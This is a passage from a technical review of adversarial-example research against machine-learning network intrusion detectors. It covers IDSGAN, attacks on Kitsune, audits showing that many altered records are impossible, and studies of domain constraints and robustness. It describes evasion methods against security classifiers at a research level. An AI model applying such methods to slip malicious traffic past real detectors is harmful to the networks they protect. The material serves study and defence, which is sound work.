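Here f is the score, h is a small number and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each feature requires two queries, so one full estimate for 41 features takes 82. The attacker needs a confidence score for every query, and each queried row must differ from the original in exactly one feature. Both requirements are easy to meet when submitting rows directly to a model, but an attacker who can only send packets usually can't meet them.

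Its designers called this attack black-box, but Rosenberg and colleagues classify it as grey-box because all three approaches start from the detector's own feature vectors. In their survey, an attacker who knows which features the detector uses has partial knowledge.

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) describes the best documented of the early attacks without gradients. The attack adapts the generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images, among other things. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other.

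In IDSGAN, the generator G receives a malicious record M and a list N of nine random numbers, and returns an altered record. The detector labels the altered records, along with ordinary harmless ones, as benign or malicious. The discriminator D learns to imitate those labels and so serves as a surrogate. It gives low scores to records that the detector would pass, and the generator's training lowers

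L = E[D(G(M, N))]

where E is the average over the malicious records and random numbers. The gradients come from the discriminator, so the method also works against detectors that have none, such as decision trees. It sets no limit on the size of a change.

Lin and colleagues restricted which features could change. They reasoned that each type of attack is defined by certain "functional" features, and that the attack still works if those stay the same. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, they kept the features of the individual connection and the counts over the past two seconds fixed. The generator could change the features that describe the connection's contents and those that summarise the last 100 connections. It also rounded yes-or-no features to 0 or 1, which avoided one kind of impossible value.

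They trained seven types of detector on half of NSL-KDD's training records and the generator on attacks from the other half, then tested with separate records. In another experiment, they fixed 12 more features chosen at random from the groups the generator had been free to change. The table gives the detection rates for denial-of-service attacks, in percent.

| Detector | Before alteration | Functional features fixed | 12 more features fixed |
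|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 |

With the extra features fixed, the k-nearest-neighbours detector, which compares each record with the most similar ones in its training data, caught almost as many attacks as before. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, still caught almost none. How well the attack worked depended heavily on which features the generator could edit. The choice of "functional" features reflects what defines an attack rather than what an attacker controls. For example, the generator could change the summaries of the last 100 connections, although these can include other people's connections.

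Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that gain access to a machine or raise a user's privileges on it. The detectors caught few of these attacks to begin with, and detection rates fell from between 0.64 and 12.66 percent to between 0 and 0.71 percent. For the random forest, detection fell from 2.44 percent to zero, which counts as a 100 percent "evasion increase rate", the measure Lin and colleagues used for comparison. Because this measure is relative to the original detection rate, it can make an attack look very effective even when the detector was already missing nearly everything.

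The method needs many labels from the detector. Half of the training set contains about 23,000 denial-of-service records, and training ran for 100 passes. If the detector labels each altered record once per pass, it produces about 2.3 million labels. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not implemented the attack on raw traffic and described the work as an academic discussion.

### Kitsune

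Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, chose a more modern target. Kitsune is an anomaly detector that Mirsky and colleagues had introduced in 2018 for small devices such as network switches. For each packet it computes more than 100 statistics about the packet and the current state of its channel. It passes groups of these to autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. They learn on traffic that Kitsune assumes to be harmless, so unusual traffic produces larger errors. For an input x with n values and a reconstruction F(x), the error is

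s(x) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − F(x)ᵢ)² / n )

A final autoencoder combines the errors into one score, and Kitsune raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

Kitsune was written in C++ and returned a score, but CleverHans required a classifier in TensorFlow, a software framework for neural networks, so Clements and colleagues rebuilt the model in TensorFlow and added a layer that turned the score into two classes. They checked that the copy's outputs matched the original's almost exactly. Then they separated the model from the program that extracts features and attacked it directly, with full knowledge of how it worked, using traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices.

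They used FGSM, JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the elastic net method (ENM). ENM extends Carlini and Wagner's attack with a penalty on the sum of the changes, which pushes many of them to zero. The table gives their results for two sets of 1,000 records.

| Attack | "Integrity": success | Features changed | "Availability": success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100 | 4% | 100 |
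| JSMA | 100% | 2.33 | 0% | none |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| ENM | 100% | 1.21 | 100% | 8.74 |

Clements and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that makes malicious traffic pass as harmless, and an availability attack as one that makes harmless traffic look malicious. But they write that the integrity attacks started from harmless records, which would make the 100 percent reported for those attacks a rate of false alarms. They also explain the weaker availability results by referring to malicious records far from the threshold. The two labels therefore seem to be swapped, and evasion was probably much harder than the 100 percent figure suggests, since FGSM and JSMA almost never achieved it and ENM had to change nearly nine features.

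According to the abstract, changing 1.38 features on average was enough. In the results, the figure for ENM is 1.21, or about one after Clements and colleagues tuned it. But the changes were large. Each feature ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and even after tuning, ENM's largest change was about 4, roughly four times that range.

Clements and colleagues recognised that distance means something different in intrusion detection than it does for images, and thought the number of changed features was probably the most suitable measure. But Kitsune's statistics all come from the same stream of packets, so changing one and leaving the other 99 unchanged may be harder for an attacker than changing many. Clements and colleagues argued that someone who understood the feature extractor could craft traffic to produce the altered features, but they left that step to future work.

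### How the studies handled the assumptions of the image attacks

The table below compares the five main studies with the six assumptions from image research. The entries for Rigaki and Elragal, Wang, and Yang and colleagues rely largely on descriptions in the survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, and "unstated" marks points those descriptions don't cover. The last row also comes from that survey, in which Rosenberg and colleagues consider white-box knowledge unreasonable in security and grey-box or black-box knowledge reasonable.

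| Assumption | Rigaki and Elragal | Wang | Yang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Clements and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can set every input | Kept | Kept, but studied the role of each feature | Kept | Relaxed: functional features fixed | Kept |
| Values are continuous, independent and on one scale | Kept | Kept | Kept | Relaxed in part: yes-or-no values rounded | Kept |
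| A small change preserves the meaning | Kept | Kept | Kept | Replaced by fixed functional features | Questioned, then kept as a count of features |
| The input is the object itself | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, with the limit acknowledged | Kept, with the limit acknowledged |
| The attacker has gradients or a good surrogate | Kept: surrogate | Kept: gradients | Relaxed in part: surrogate or queries | Kept: surrogate trained on the detector's labels | Kept: gradients |
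| The model stays fixed | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Kept | Kept |
| Reasonable attacker knowledge, according to the survey | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The standard for a "yes" in the last row is modest. IDSGAN meets it even though the attacker must know every feature and collect perhaps millions of verdicts from the detector. The row also doesn't show whether the attack produces any traffic. Rosenberg and colleagues record that separately in their survey, where eight of the nine early attacks on intrusion detectors produced only altered feature vectors.

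The other early attacks in the survey were similar but used other data. Ibitoye and colleagues (2019) used FGSM, BIM and PGD against two neural networks trained on traffic from internet-connected devices. Huang and colleagues (2019) attacked detectors of port scans, in which an intruder checks which services a machine offers. They also used JSMA for the reverse purpose, making regular traffic look malicious, which could overwhelm operators with false alarms.

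### The researchers' own case

These researchers presented their attacks mainly as warnings to people who build detectors. Rigaki argued in a thesis that anyone who uses machine learning for intrusion detection should evaluate how well it withstands an adversary. Lin and colleagues wanted more research on attacks so that detectors could improve. Clements and colleagues argued that high accuracy on ordinary attacks is no evidence of security, and that a model not tested against adversarial examples could become the weakest part of the system it protects.

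That argument holds even if no packets could produce the altered records. Test-set accuracy measures how a model handles traffic that nobody chose to mislead it, and these experiments showed that a model can do well on such traffic and still fail on inputs chosen to fool it. But an operator is only at risk from mistakes that real traffic can trigger, and later audits found that real traffic could not produce many of these examples. If that is true of every record that fools a detector, the detector may be safe from this kind of attack on the network even though it failed in the experiment.

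Clements and colleagues gave another reason to take the results seriously. They expected future detectors to learn directly from traffic, without expert-designed features, so attackers would no longer need to understand the feature extractor. However, the altered packets would still have to reach the target and carry out the attack.

The experiments showed that even detectors with only 41 features were vulnerable, at least when the changes were large enough, although Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples partly by the huge number of inputs in an image. A lack of useful gradients did not by itself protect a model. Rigaki and Elragal's altered records transferred to tree-based models, and IDSGAN reduced such models' detection rates to nearly zero.

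## Whether the altered records could exist: audits from 2020 on

Most early researchers let their attacks write almost any number into any column. Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020) repeated the usual experiment in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, then checked whether real traffic could have produced the altered records. For three of the seven attacks, none of the records could have come from real traffic.

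### The experiment

Merzouk and colleagues deliberately chose a detector like those in earlier studies. It was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on NSL-KDD to separate normal from malicious records. One-hot encoding expanded the 41 features to about 120 columns, which they scaled to values between 0 and 1. They altered only the malicious records in the test set, so their detection rates measure evasion directly.

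The attacks were FGSM and BIM with a perturbation limit of 0.1, DeepFool, JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's attack in its L2, L∞ and L0 versions. The detector caught 75.11 percent of the malicious records before alteration and 24.88 percent after FGSM, BIM or JSMA. The L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the rate most, to 22.73 percent, and the L∞ version lowered it least, to 28.13 percent.

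These figures probably understate how well the attacks worked. The detector originally missed 24.89 percent of the records, almost exactly the share it caught after FGSM, BIM or JSMA. The match suggests that these attacks reversed every prediction, so the detector now caught only the records it had first missed. That would happen if the attacks pushed each record away from the model's original prediction, whether or not it was correct. An intruder has no reason to alter an attack that already goes unnoticed, so a fairer success rate would count only the records the detector caught at first. That rate was probably close to 100 percent.

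### What was wrong with the records

One record that FGSM altered contained these values. FGSM moves every column by exactly its budget, here 0.1, so the original values can be calculated from the altered ones.

| Column | Meaning | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telnet | Whether the connection used Telnet, a remote login service | 0 | 0.1 |
| Logged-in | Whether a login succeeded | 0 | −0.1 |
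| Same-srv-rate | Share of recent connections that went to the same service | 1 | 1.1 |

A connection either uses Telnet or does not, so a value of 0.1 is impossible, and no share can exceed 1. FGSM had also changed the column for IRC, a chat service, although a connection belongs to only one service. Merzouk and colleagues derived four criteria that a record has to meet from such cases.

**Value ranges.** Each value must lie within the range its feature can take. Merzouk and colleagues counted a value as a violation if it fell below the smallest or above the largest value in the test set. These limits are stricter than the range of possible values, since a flow could carry more bytes than any flow in the test set.

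**Binary values.** A yes-or-no column must hold 0 or 1.

One-hot encoding turns a single categorical feature into several columns, exactly one of which must hold 1, so a record can't be both IRC and Telnet.

A record's values must also make sense together (semantic links). SSH runs over TCP, so a record that combines SSH with UDP is impossible even though each value is valid by itself.

Merzouk and colleagues counted violations of only the first three criteria, because nobody had written down the semantic links between features. They proposed finding these links through correlations, such as the strong correlation between two of NSL-KDD's error rates. But a correlation may only reflect how one test network behaved, and a strict rule, such as that a mean must lie between the minimum and maximum, need not produce a strong correlation. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin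 and colleagues tested such rules directly.

Every record that FGSM, BIM or DeepFool altered violated all three criteria that Merzouk and colleagues checked. These attacks keep the largest change or the straight-line distance from the original small by spreading the change over nearly all the columns. This makes the change hard to see in a picture, but in a flow record it puts small fractions into dozens of columns that allow only 0 or 1.

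Merzouk and colleagues did not clip the altered values to the valid range, noting that few earlier studies had specified their settings. This inflated the range errors, since clipping would have returned Same-srv-rate to 1 and Logged-in to 0. Even with clipping, the record would have been invalid, because its Telnet value would have stayed at 0.1 in a column that must be 0 or 1. More than 80 of the columns encode a protocol, a service or a connection status, and a clipped FGSM record could be valid only if none of its yes-or-no columns had moved to a value between 0 and 1.

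Clipping would have made more difference to Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its L2 version changed about 14 columns on average and almost never activated two categories at once, but in one record it set Logged-in to 1.84 and Same-srv-rate to 2.31. Clipping would reduce both to 1, a possible value, but the record might then no longer fool the detector. The L0 version changed only 3.7 columns on average, but the largest change averaged 0.9, nearly the whole range of a column.

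JSMA came closest to producing plausible records. It changed two columns on average and never more than four, often byte counts, which can take large values. Only 0.01 percent of its records had a value out of range, but 67.29 percent had a non-binary value in a yes-or-no column and 67.27 percent belonged to several categories. The last two figures are nearly equal probably because both faults came from adding a small amount to a service column that should have stayed at 0. About a third of JSMA's records passed all three checks.

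Merzouk and colleagues accepted that their criteria can rule a record out but can't establish that traffic could produce it. Suppose an attack raises a flow's byte count to a million and leaves its packet count at 1. Both numbers are within range and no yes-or-no column has changed, but a single packet can't carry a million bytes.

### Results on newer data

Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), includes an extended version of the audit that the same four researchers published in 2022. They added two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, and again did not clip the results. CIDDS-001 dates from 2017 and contains four weeks of simulated office traffic and attacks.

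The detectors with higher detection rates on unaltered attacks had lower rates on altered ones. Under FGSM, the detection rate fell from 74.20 to 25.80 percent on NSL-KDD, from 88.01 to 11.99 percent on UNSW-NB15, and from 99.52 to 0.47 percent on CIDDS-001. Each pair again adds up to 100 percent or very nearly, as it would if the attack had reversed every verdict. BIM and JSMA gave the same rates to within 0.01 percentage points. The researchers noticed that the three attacks agreed and that on UNSW-NB15 they had succeeded on exactly the same records, but knew of no explanation.

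FGSM, BIM and DeepFool again violated all three criteria in every record, on every dataset. DeepFool set the number of bytes received to −200 megabytes, and FGSM gave a connection a duration of −22 seconds. The L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a time-to-live of 474. The time-to-live limits how many machines may forward a packet, and its field in the packet header holds values only up to 255.

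The results varied much more for the two attacks that change the fewest columns. The table shows the detection rate after each attack and the share of altered records that violated each criterion, all in percent.

| Attack and dataset | Detection rate | Out of range | Non-binary | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner L0, NSL-KDD | 23.26 | 70.27 | 58.01 | 0.24 |
| Carlini and Wagner L0, UNSW-NB15 | 11.03 | 32.77 | 15.19 | 0.02 |
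| Carlini and Wagner L0, CIDDS-001 | 9.03 | 0.43 | 99.74 | 0.48 |
| JSMA, NSL-KDD | 25.79 | 0.01 | 31.93 | 31.02 |
| JSMA, UNSW-NB15 | 11.99 | 6.52 | 68.32 | 68.32 |
| JSMA, CIDDS-001 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On CIDDS-001, JSMA defeated the detector almost completely, and about 99 percent of its records passed every check the researchers counted. On UNSW-NB15, at least half of the records from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack also passed. Merzouk nevertheless concludes that altered records cannot be turned into attacks on a network, because attackers can't control every feature or change one by any amount. That objection is fair for FGSM, which needs control of every column, but the counts for JSMA on CIDDS-001 do not support so strong a conclusion. Only an attempt to produce the traffic could show whether such an attack is possible.

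The exact shares also vary between experiments. On NSL-KDD, JSMA's share of records with non-binary values was 67.29 percent in 2020 and 31.93 percent in 2022, although the design of the detector and the attack had hardly changed. JSMA chooses columns using the gradients of one trained network, so it may well choose different columns for a newly trained one. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool fail because of how they spread their changes, so their failure is much more likely to hold for other detectors.

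On UNSW-NB15, all seven attacks often changed the feature that counts how many of the last 100 connections had the same source and destination. JSMA changed it in 88 percent of its records. An intruder can raise this count by making connections, but everyone else's traffic determines how soon those connections drop out of the last 100. None of the four criteria covers who controls a value, so a record can meet them all even if an intruder couldn't produce it.

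### Whether the altered record is still an attack

Even if real traffic could produce an altered record, that record may no longer describe an attack. In the experience report *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular adversarial attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggested that the resulting misclassifications might come from distorting the class of traffic rather than from any weakness in the detector.

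A flood of 5,000 packets per second might overwhelm a small server. Suppose an attack on the feature vector lowers the packet rate in the record to 5 per second, and the detector then classifies the record as benign. The experimenter counts this as a successful evasion because the original record was labeled "denial of service". But the server could easily handle 5 packets per second, so "benign" might well be the right label for real traffic that matched the new record.

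If a classifier mistakes an altered image of a 7 for a 3, anyone can look at the image and see that it is still a 7. The label depends only on what the image shows, which is all in the pixels.

The label of a flow record comes from outside the record, for example from a timetable of staged attacks. The same record may match both harmful and harmless packet exchanges, so even an expert may be unable to tell from the numbers whether an altered record is still an attack. To find out, someone would have to send the packets and see what happened to the target, as Ptacek and Newsham did in 1998. A record that no traffic can produce, such as one with Telnet at 0.1, has no correct label.

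How much this matters depends on the type of attack. A flood does its damage through volume and speed, which flow features measure directly, so changing those features can easily remove the harm. The objection is weaker for a single malformed request that takes over a server, because the damage comes from the request's contents, which most flow features describe only indirectly. An intruder could pad or slow down such a connection and still take over the server, and a detector that let it pass would have missed a real attack. Catillo and colleagues tested only normal and denial-of-service traffic, and the objection is strongest for the latter. They described their results as an initial warning.

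Lin and colleagues kept each attack's "functional" features fixed. This is a better way to preserve the label than limiting the size of the change, since size does not determine whether the attack remains harmful. But they did not test whether the altered attacks still worked.

The problem also affects adversarial training, a common defence in which engineers add altered records to the training data under their original labels so that the detector learns to flag them. If some of those records now describe harmless traffic, the detector learns to flag that too, which could mean more false alarms. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, examined whether training on FGSM examples prepares a detector for attacks that alter the traffic itself. They used normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled test network, and altered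 it both in the feature vectors and before feature extraction. They concluded that such training was of questionable value, especially against changes made before feature extraction.

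## Whether the rules of network traffic protect a detector, 2020 to 2026

If the rules of network traffic make most altered records impossible, an attacker has fewer ways to fool a detector. From 2020, researchers asked whether this makes intrusion detectors naturally safer than image classifiers. A group centred on Pennsylvania State University first concluded that it does not, then a year later published evidence that the rules do help. Together, the experiments up to 2026 suggest that rules about how features must fit together do little to stop an attack designed to follow them. Which features the attacker can change, and by how much, seems to matter more.

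### How to write the rules down

Domain constraints are rules that every record of real traffic obeys. Researchers write them in several forms. Take the login attempt described earlier, which lasted two seconds, with 12 packets forward and 10 back. The attacker does not send the server's 10 packets, so an experimenter may declare their number and sizes fixed. Strictly speaking, this restricts the attacker rather than the traffic, since a server could well have sent 11. A range rule sets a lowest and highest value for a feature, for example that no count is negative. An if-then rule ties one feature to others: if the protocol is UDP, every count of TCP flags must be 0. An identity gives one feature as a formula of others:

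packets per second = (forward packets + backward packets) / duration

Adding six forward packets to the login attempt raises the total to 28, so the rate has to rise from 11 to 14 unless the duration changes too.

An attack program can correct the record after every change, or make all its changes first and then try to repair the record. This choice affected the results considerably.

### Learning rules from data

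Some researchers infer the rules from a dataset instead of writing them by hand. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, started from the protocol, because it limits what else a record can contain. Their rules have the form

xₖ ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∈ Y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

Sheatsley and colleagues require that if a record uses protocol k, each feature i has a value from the permitted set Yᵢ. Their program permits a feature for a protocol if at least one training record combines the two. On NSL-KDD, this left 112 columns open to TCP records, 27 to UDP and 29 to ICMP, according to the fuller version of their paper, published in 2022. They acknowledged that the method may forbid combinations that networks allow but the dataset lacks.

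Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned rules among all the features, using an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It begins with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that some record in the data breaks. Suppose the data contain SSH over TCP, NTP (which sets computers' clocks) over UDP, and DNS (which looks up internet addresses) over both. Two rules survive:

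- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is DNS or SSH.

Together they correctly exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. But if nobody on the test network had used DNS over TCP, the algorithm would have excluded that as well, although DNS uses TCP for long replies. Its input contains no examples of impossible records, so it cannot distinguish impossible records from possible ones that are missing from the input.

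More detailed rules forbid more. Sheatsley and colleagues give an example with two features that each take four values, which makes 16 combinations, of which the data contain four. The least detailed rules allow seven combinations, more detailed ones allow five, and the most detailed allow only the four in the data. Because the most detailed rules amount to a copy of the dataset, they never allow an impossible record, but they also reject every valid record that is new. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore used the least detailed rules, which give the attacker the most freedom. For NSL-KDD, 5,330 rules remained.

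Even these rules reject some real traffic. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from NSL-KDD's training records alone, 1.7 percent of the genuine test records broke them. The error rate could well be higher for altered records, which are unusual by design. For numerical features, the method clusters the observed values and can forbid any value that falls between clusters. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of internet packets, which are mostly either small or large, although medium-sized ones are possible.

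Some of the learned rules were true rules of TCP; for example, a rejected connection carries no data. Another described how the staged attacks had behaved: when connections to a particular service failed during the opening exchange, they went to many different machines, almost always because someone was scanning the network.

### One research group, two conclusions

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether the rules of network traffic make detectors harder to fool, and concluded that they do not. They adapted JSMA, an attack that changes a few features one at a time, so that it could raise or lower each feature and would correct the record after every change. In one example, the attack changes the service of a UDP record from TFTP to FTP. FTP requires TCP, so it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to 0 every feature that a TCP record cannot have.

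On NSL-KDD, the attack made 99 to 100 percent of the malicious records pass as benign, depending on which of five neural networks it targeted, and on UNSW-NB15 it succeeded every time. Sheatsley and colleagues excluded malicious records that the detector had already missed, so those did not inflate the rates. In one run on NSL-KDD, the attack changed about four of 123 columns on average, but only 3.99 percent of the records of users gaining extra privileges passed as benign.

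The success rates were about as high as on two image datasets, of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Across the two network datasets, records made to fool one neural network also fooled the others 73 percent of the time on average, compared with at most 3 percent for altered traffic signs.

In nearly all the altered NSL-KDD records, the attack had set the service to IRC, a chat service, and raised a count of file accesses. Both are strong signs of a benign record in NSL-KDD, and Sheatsley and colleagues thought that such lopsided features partly explained why the detectors were so easy to fool. But someone attacking a web server cannot switch to IRC and still attack it, even if the altered record obeys every rule.

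Sheatsley and colleagues repeated the attack with random sets of NSL-KDD's features frozen, to allow for features the attacker can't control. They used 317 records that the detector had classified especially confidently and up to 1,500 random sets for each number of frozen features, which gave almost 17.7 million altered records. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and was still just under 50 percent with five.

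This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on a few special features. However, a real intruder is unable to change a specific set of features, which includes much of what the other machine sends and whatever depends on other people's connections. An average over random sets does not measure how well an intruder would do without changing those specific features.

A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the rules make a model more robust. This time they used PGD, which does not account for the rules, on NSL-KDD and on a dataset of phishing websites. After more than 10 small steps, at least 60 percent of the altered records, and as many as 82 percent, broke a learned rule. A second program then tried to repair the invalid records by changing up to a fifth of their features. In one experiment, this restored 34 percent of the model's accuracy.

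Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. The 34 percent figure is for phishing websites, not network traffic. When the repair failed, Sheatsley and colleagues counted the record as correctly classified, reasoning that it could not exist. PGD's rule violations therefore raised the measured accuracy, whereas an attacker would presumably discard the record and try another.

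Their own alternative to PGD changed one feature at a time, as JSMA does. After 10 steps, at most 10 percent of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60 percent for PGD. The second program could repair nearly all of them.

The detectors also differed. The time needed to learn the rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11. This removed the service and the count of file accesses, the two features the earlier attack had relied on most. The later rules were also stricter. Every altered record had to obey the learned rules and stay within the values observed for its type of attack. A flood, for example, had to keep a flood's packet rate. This partly answers Catillo and colleagues' objection that an altered flood may no longer be a flood.

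The 82 percent figure therefore mainly measures how poorly PGD suits flow records. The two studies are compatible if the rules invalidate most changes made without regard to them but leave enough valid changes for an attack that takes the rules into account, at least under the looser rules of 2020.

### Costs and recalculated features

An attacker can change some traffic features more easily than others, a difference that is lost when each feature is treated as either changeable or fixed. For instance, an attacker can easily pad a packet but can influence only indirectly how quickly a server answers. In *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020) included the difficulty of changing each feature in the formula that the attack optimises, and proposed a measure of how difficult an attack is. Their attacks still succeeded against deep-learning detectors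 on two benchmark datasets. The paper revived an idea from Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, which had also accounted for the difficulty of each change, whereas image researchers had measured the size of the change. However, the results depend on the difficulty that the experimenter assigns to each change, and flow datasets contain no information about how much effort a change would take.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handled arithmetic identities between features by recalculating the dependent features. Their attack is a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every malicious record. Sheatsley and colleagues had already found sets of six changes that fooled their neural networks on every NSL-KDD record they tried, although decision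 trees failed on only 16 to 50 percent. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues used did not cover arithmetic relationships between features.

Zhang and colleagues used records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each with 76 features. The attack could change five of them: the numbers of packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration. A program then recalculated eight features that depend on those five, such as rates and average sizes, and left the other 63 unchanged. The detector was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Because Zhang and colleagues gave future rewards almost no weight, the detector probably behaved much like an ordinary classifier.

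The restrictions reduced BIM's performance by more than 50 percent. With the largest budget, 0.04 of each feature's range, it made the detector miss about 40 percent of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues then designed a universal perturbation that dominates the network's output, so that the network responds to an altered record much as it would to the perturbation alone. Under the same restrictions, this perturbation made the detector miss about 90 percent of the attacks. A better-suited attack evidently recovered much of the performance lost to the restrictions.

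The attacker in these experiments had full knowledge of the model and could set the numbers of packets and bytes that the other machine sends, though a real intruder can only influence those numbers. The rules were also incomplete, because the program recalculated the average packet size but not the largest and smallest sizes, so the average could exceed the maximum. A follow-up by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, kept the same recalculation and the assumption of full knowledge, and reported still more effective attacks.

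### The same attacks with and without the identities

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran attacks with and without enforcing identities, keeping the other restrictions the same. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 because other researchers had found errors in the original's flows and labels. Zaro trained four detectors: a random forest; XGBoost, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones; a convolutional neural network; and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. With thresholds set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, each detector caught at least 99.9 percent of unaltered attacks of the types it had trained on.

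Zaro treated 42 of the 82 features as under the attacker's control. These 42 describe the packets the attacker sends, their timing, the flow's duration, and totals and averages for the whole flow. Features of the server's replies, TCP flags and the protocol stayed fixed.

Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale, where a budget limits the factor by which a value can grow or shrink. A step of size ε multiplies 1 + |x| by

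exp(εσ)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. For half of the 42 features, a budget of 0.2 allows a factor of at least 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 a factor of at least 5. Zaro thought an intruder could plausibly manage the smaller change and used the larger one as a stress test. After each alteration, a program clipped values to the range in the training data, rounded whole-number features and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

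Besides FGSM and PGD, Zaro used a search modeled on SimBA, a method from image research. The search changes one feature at a time and keeps the change if the detector's score falls, so it needs no gradients and works on decision trees. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector still caught.

| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
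| Random changes, ε = 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| PGD through a surrogate, ε = 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| PGD with full access, ε = 0.2 | not applicable | not applicable | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| PGD with full access, ε = 0.5 | not applicable | not applicable | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA, ε = 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| SimBA, ε = 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| SimBA, ε = 0.5, identities enforced | 99.7 | 99.4 | 20.7 | 65.6 |

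The two neural networks resisted the attacks well at a perturbation budget of 0.2 but failed at 0.5. SimBA did more damage than PGD at both budgets, although it used only the detector's scores and PGD had full access to the model. A test with PGD alone would have made both networks look more robust than they were.

The tree-based detectors barely changed. To check whether the search had been too weak, Zaro turned the question into an optimisation problem that a solver can settle exactly. In each run, the solver tested a sample of up to 200 flows per attack type. It proved that at least 99.8 percent of the sampled flows could not be hidden from the random forest by any permitted change at 0.2. For XGBoost, the figure rounded to 100 percent.

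Lin and colleagues' IDSGAN had evaded a random forest almost completely, but with far fewer restrictions. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on the server's replies and the TCP flags, which the attack could not change, but did not verify this. Repeating the attack with all 82 features open to change would be one way to test it.

Zaro then checked the altered flows against eight identities, including that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. The share of altered flows that broke a given identity, averaged over the eight, was 74 to 93 percent, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, it was 74 to 81 percent.

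When Zaro repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step, the results hardly changed (last two rows of the table). None of the differences at a budget of 0.5 was statistically significant. At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate rose from 90.9 to 94.3 percent for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6 to 93.2 percent for the FT-Transformer. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed, because there were only five runs and the convolutional network's detection rate under SimBA at 0.5 ranged from 7.1 to 31.5 percent across them, but enforcing the identities clearly did not protect the neural networks.

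Zhang and colleagues compared a BIM attack that could change every feature with one that had to recalculate eight features and leave 63 unchanged. Recalculation made very little difference in Zaro's experiments, so the fixed features probably account for most of BIM's loss of effectiveness.

### Robustness and unseen attacks

Zaro originally planned to use altered records as a substitute for zero-day attacks, which are attacks of a kind absent from the training data. To check this substitution, Zaro retrained the detectors six times, each time leaving out a different one of the six attack families and testing the detectors on it. The detectors that had withstood the altered records missed many of the unseen attacks. In the table, the first column of figures gives the lowest detection rate under any attack with a budget up to 0.2, and the second gives the average rate for unseen families,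 both in percent.

| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | 71.8 |

Every detector caught the unseen distributed floods, probably because they resemble the single-source denial-of-service attacks that were still in the training data. When the single-source attacks were left out instead, the tree-based detectors caught about 98 percent of them and the neural networks about 4 percent. For unseen password-guessing attacks, the random forest caught 57 percent and the other three detectors at most 4 percent.

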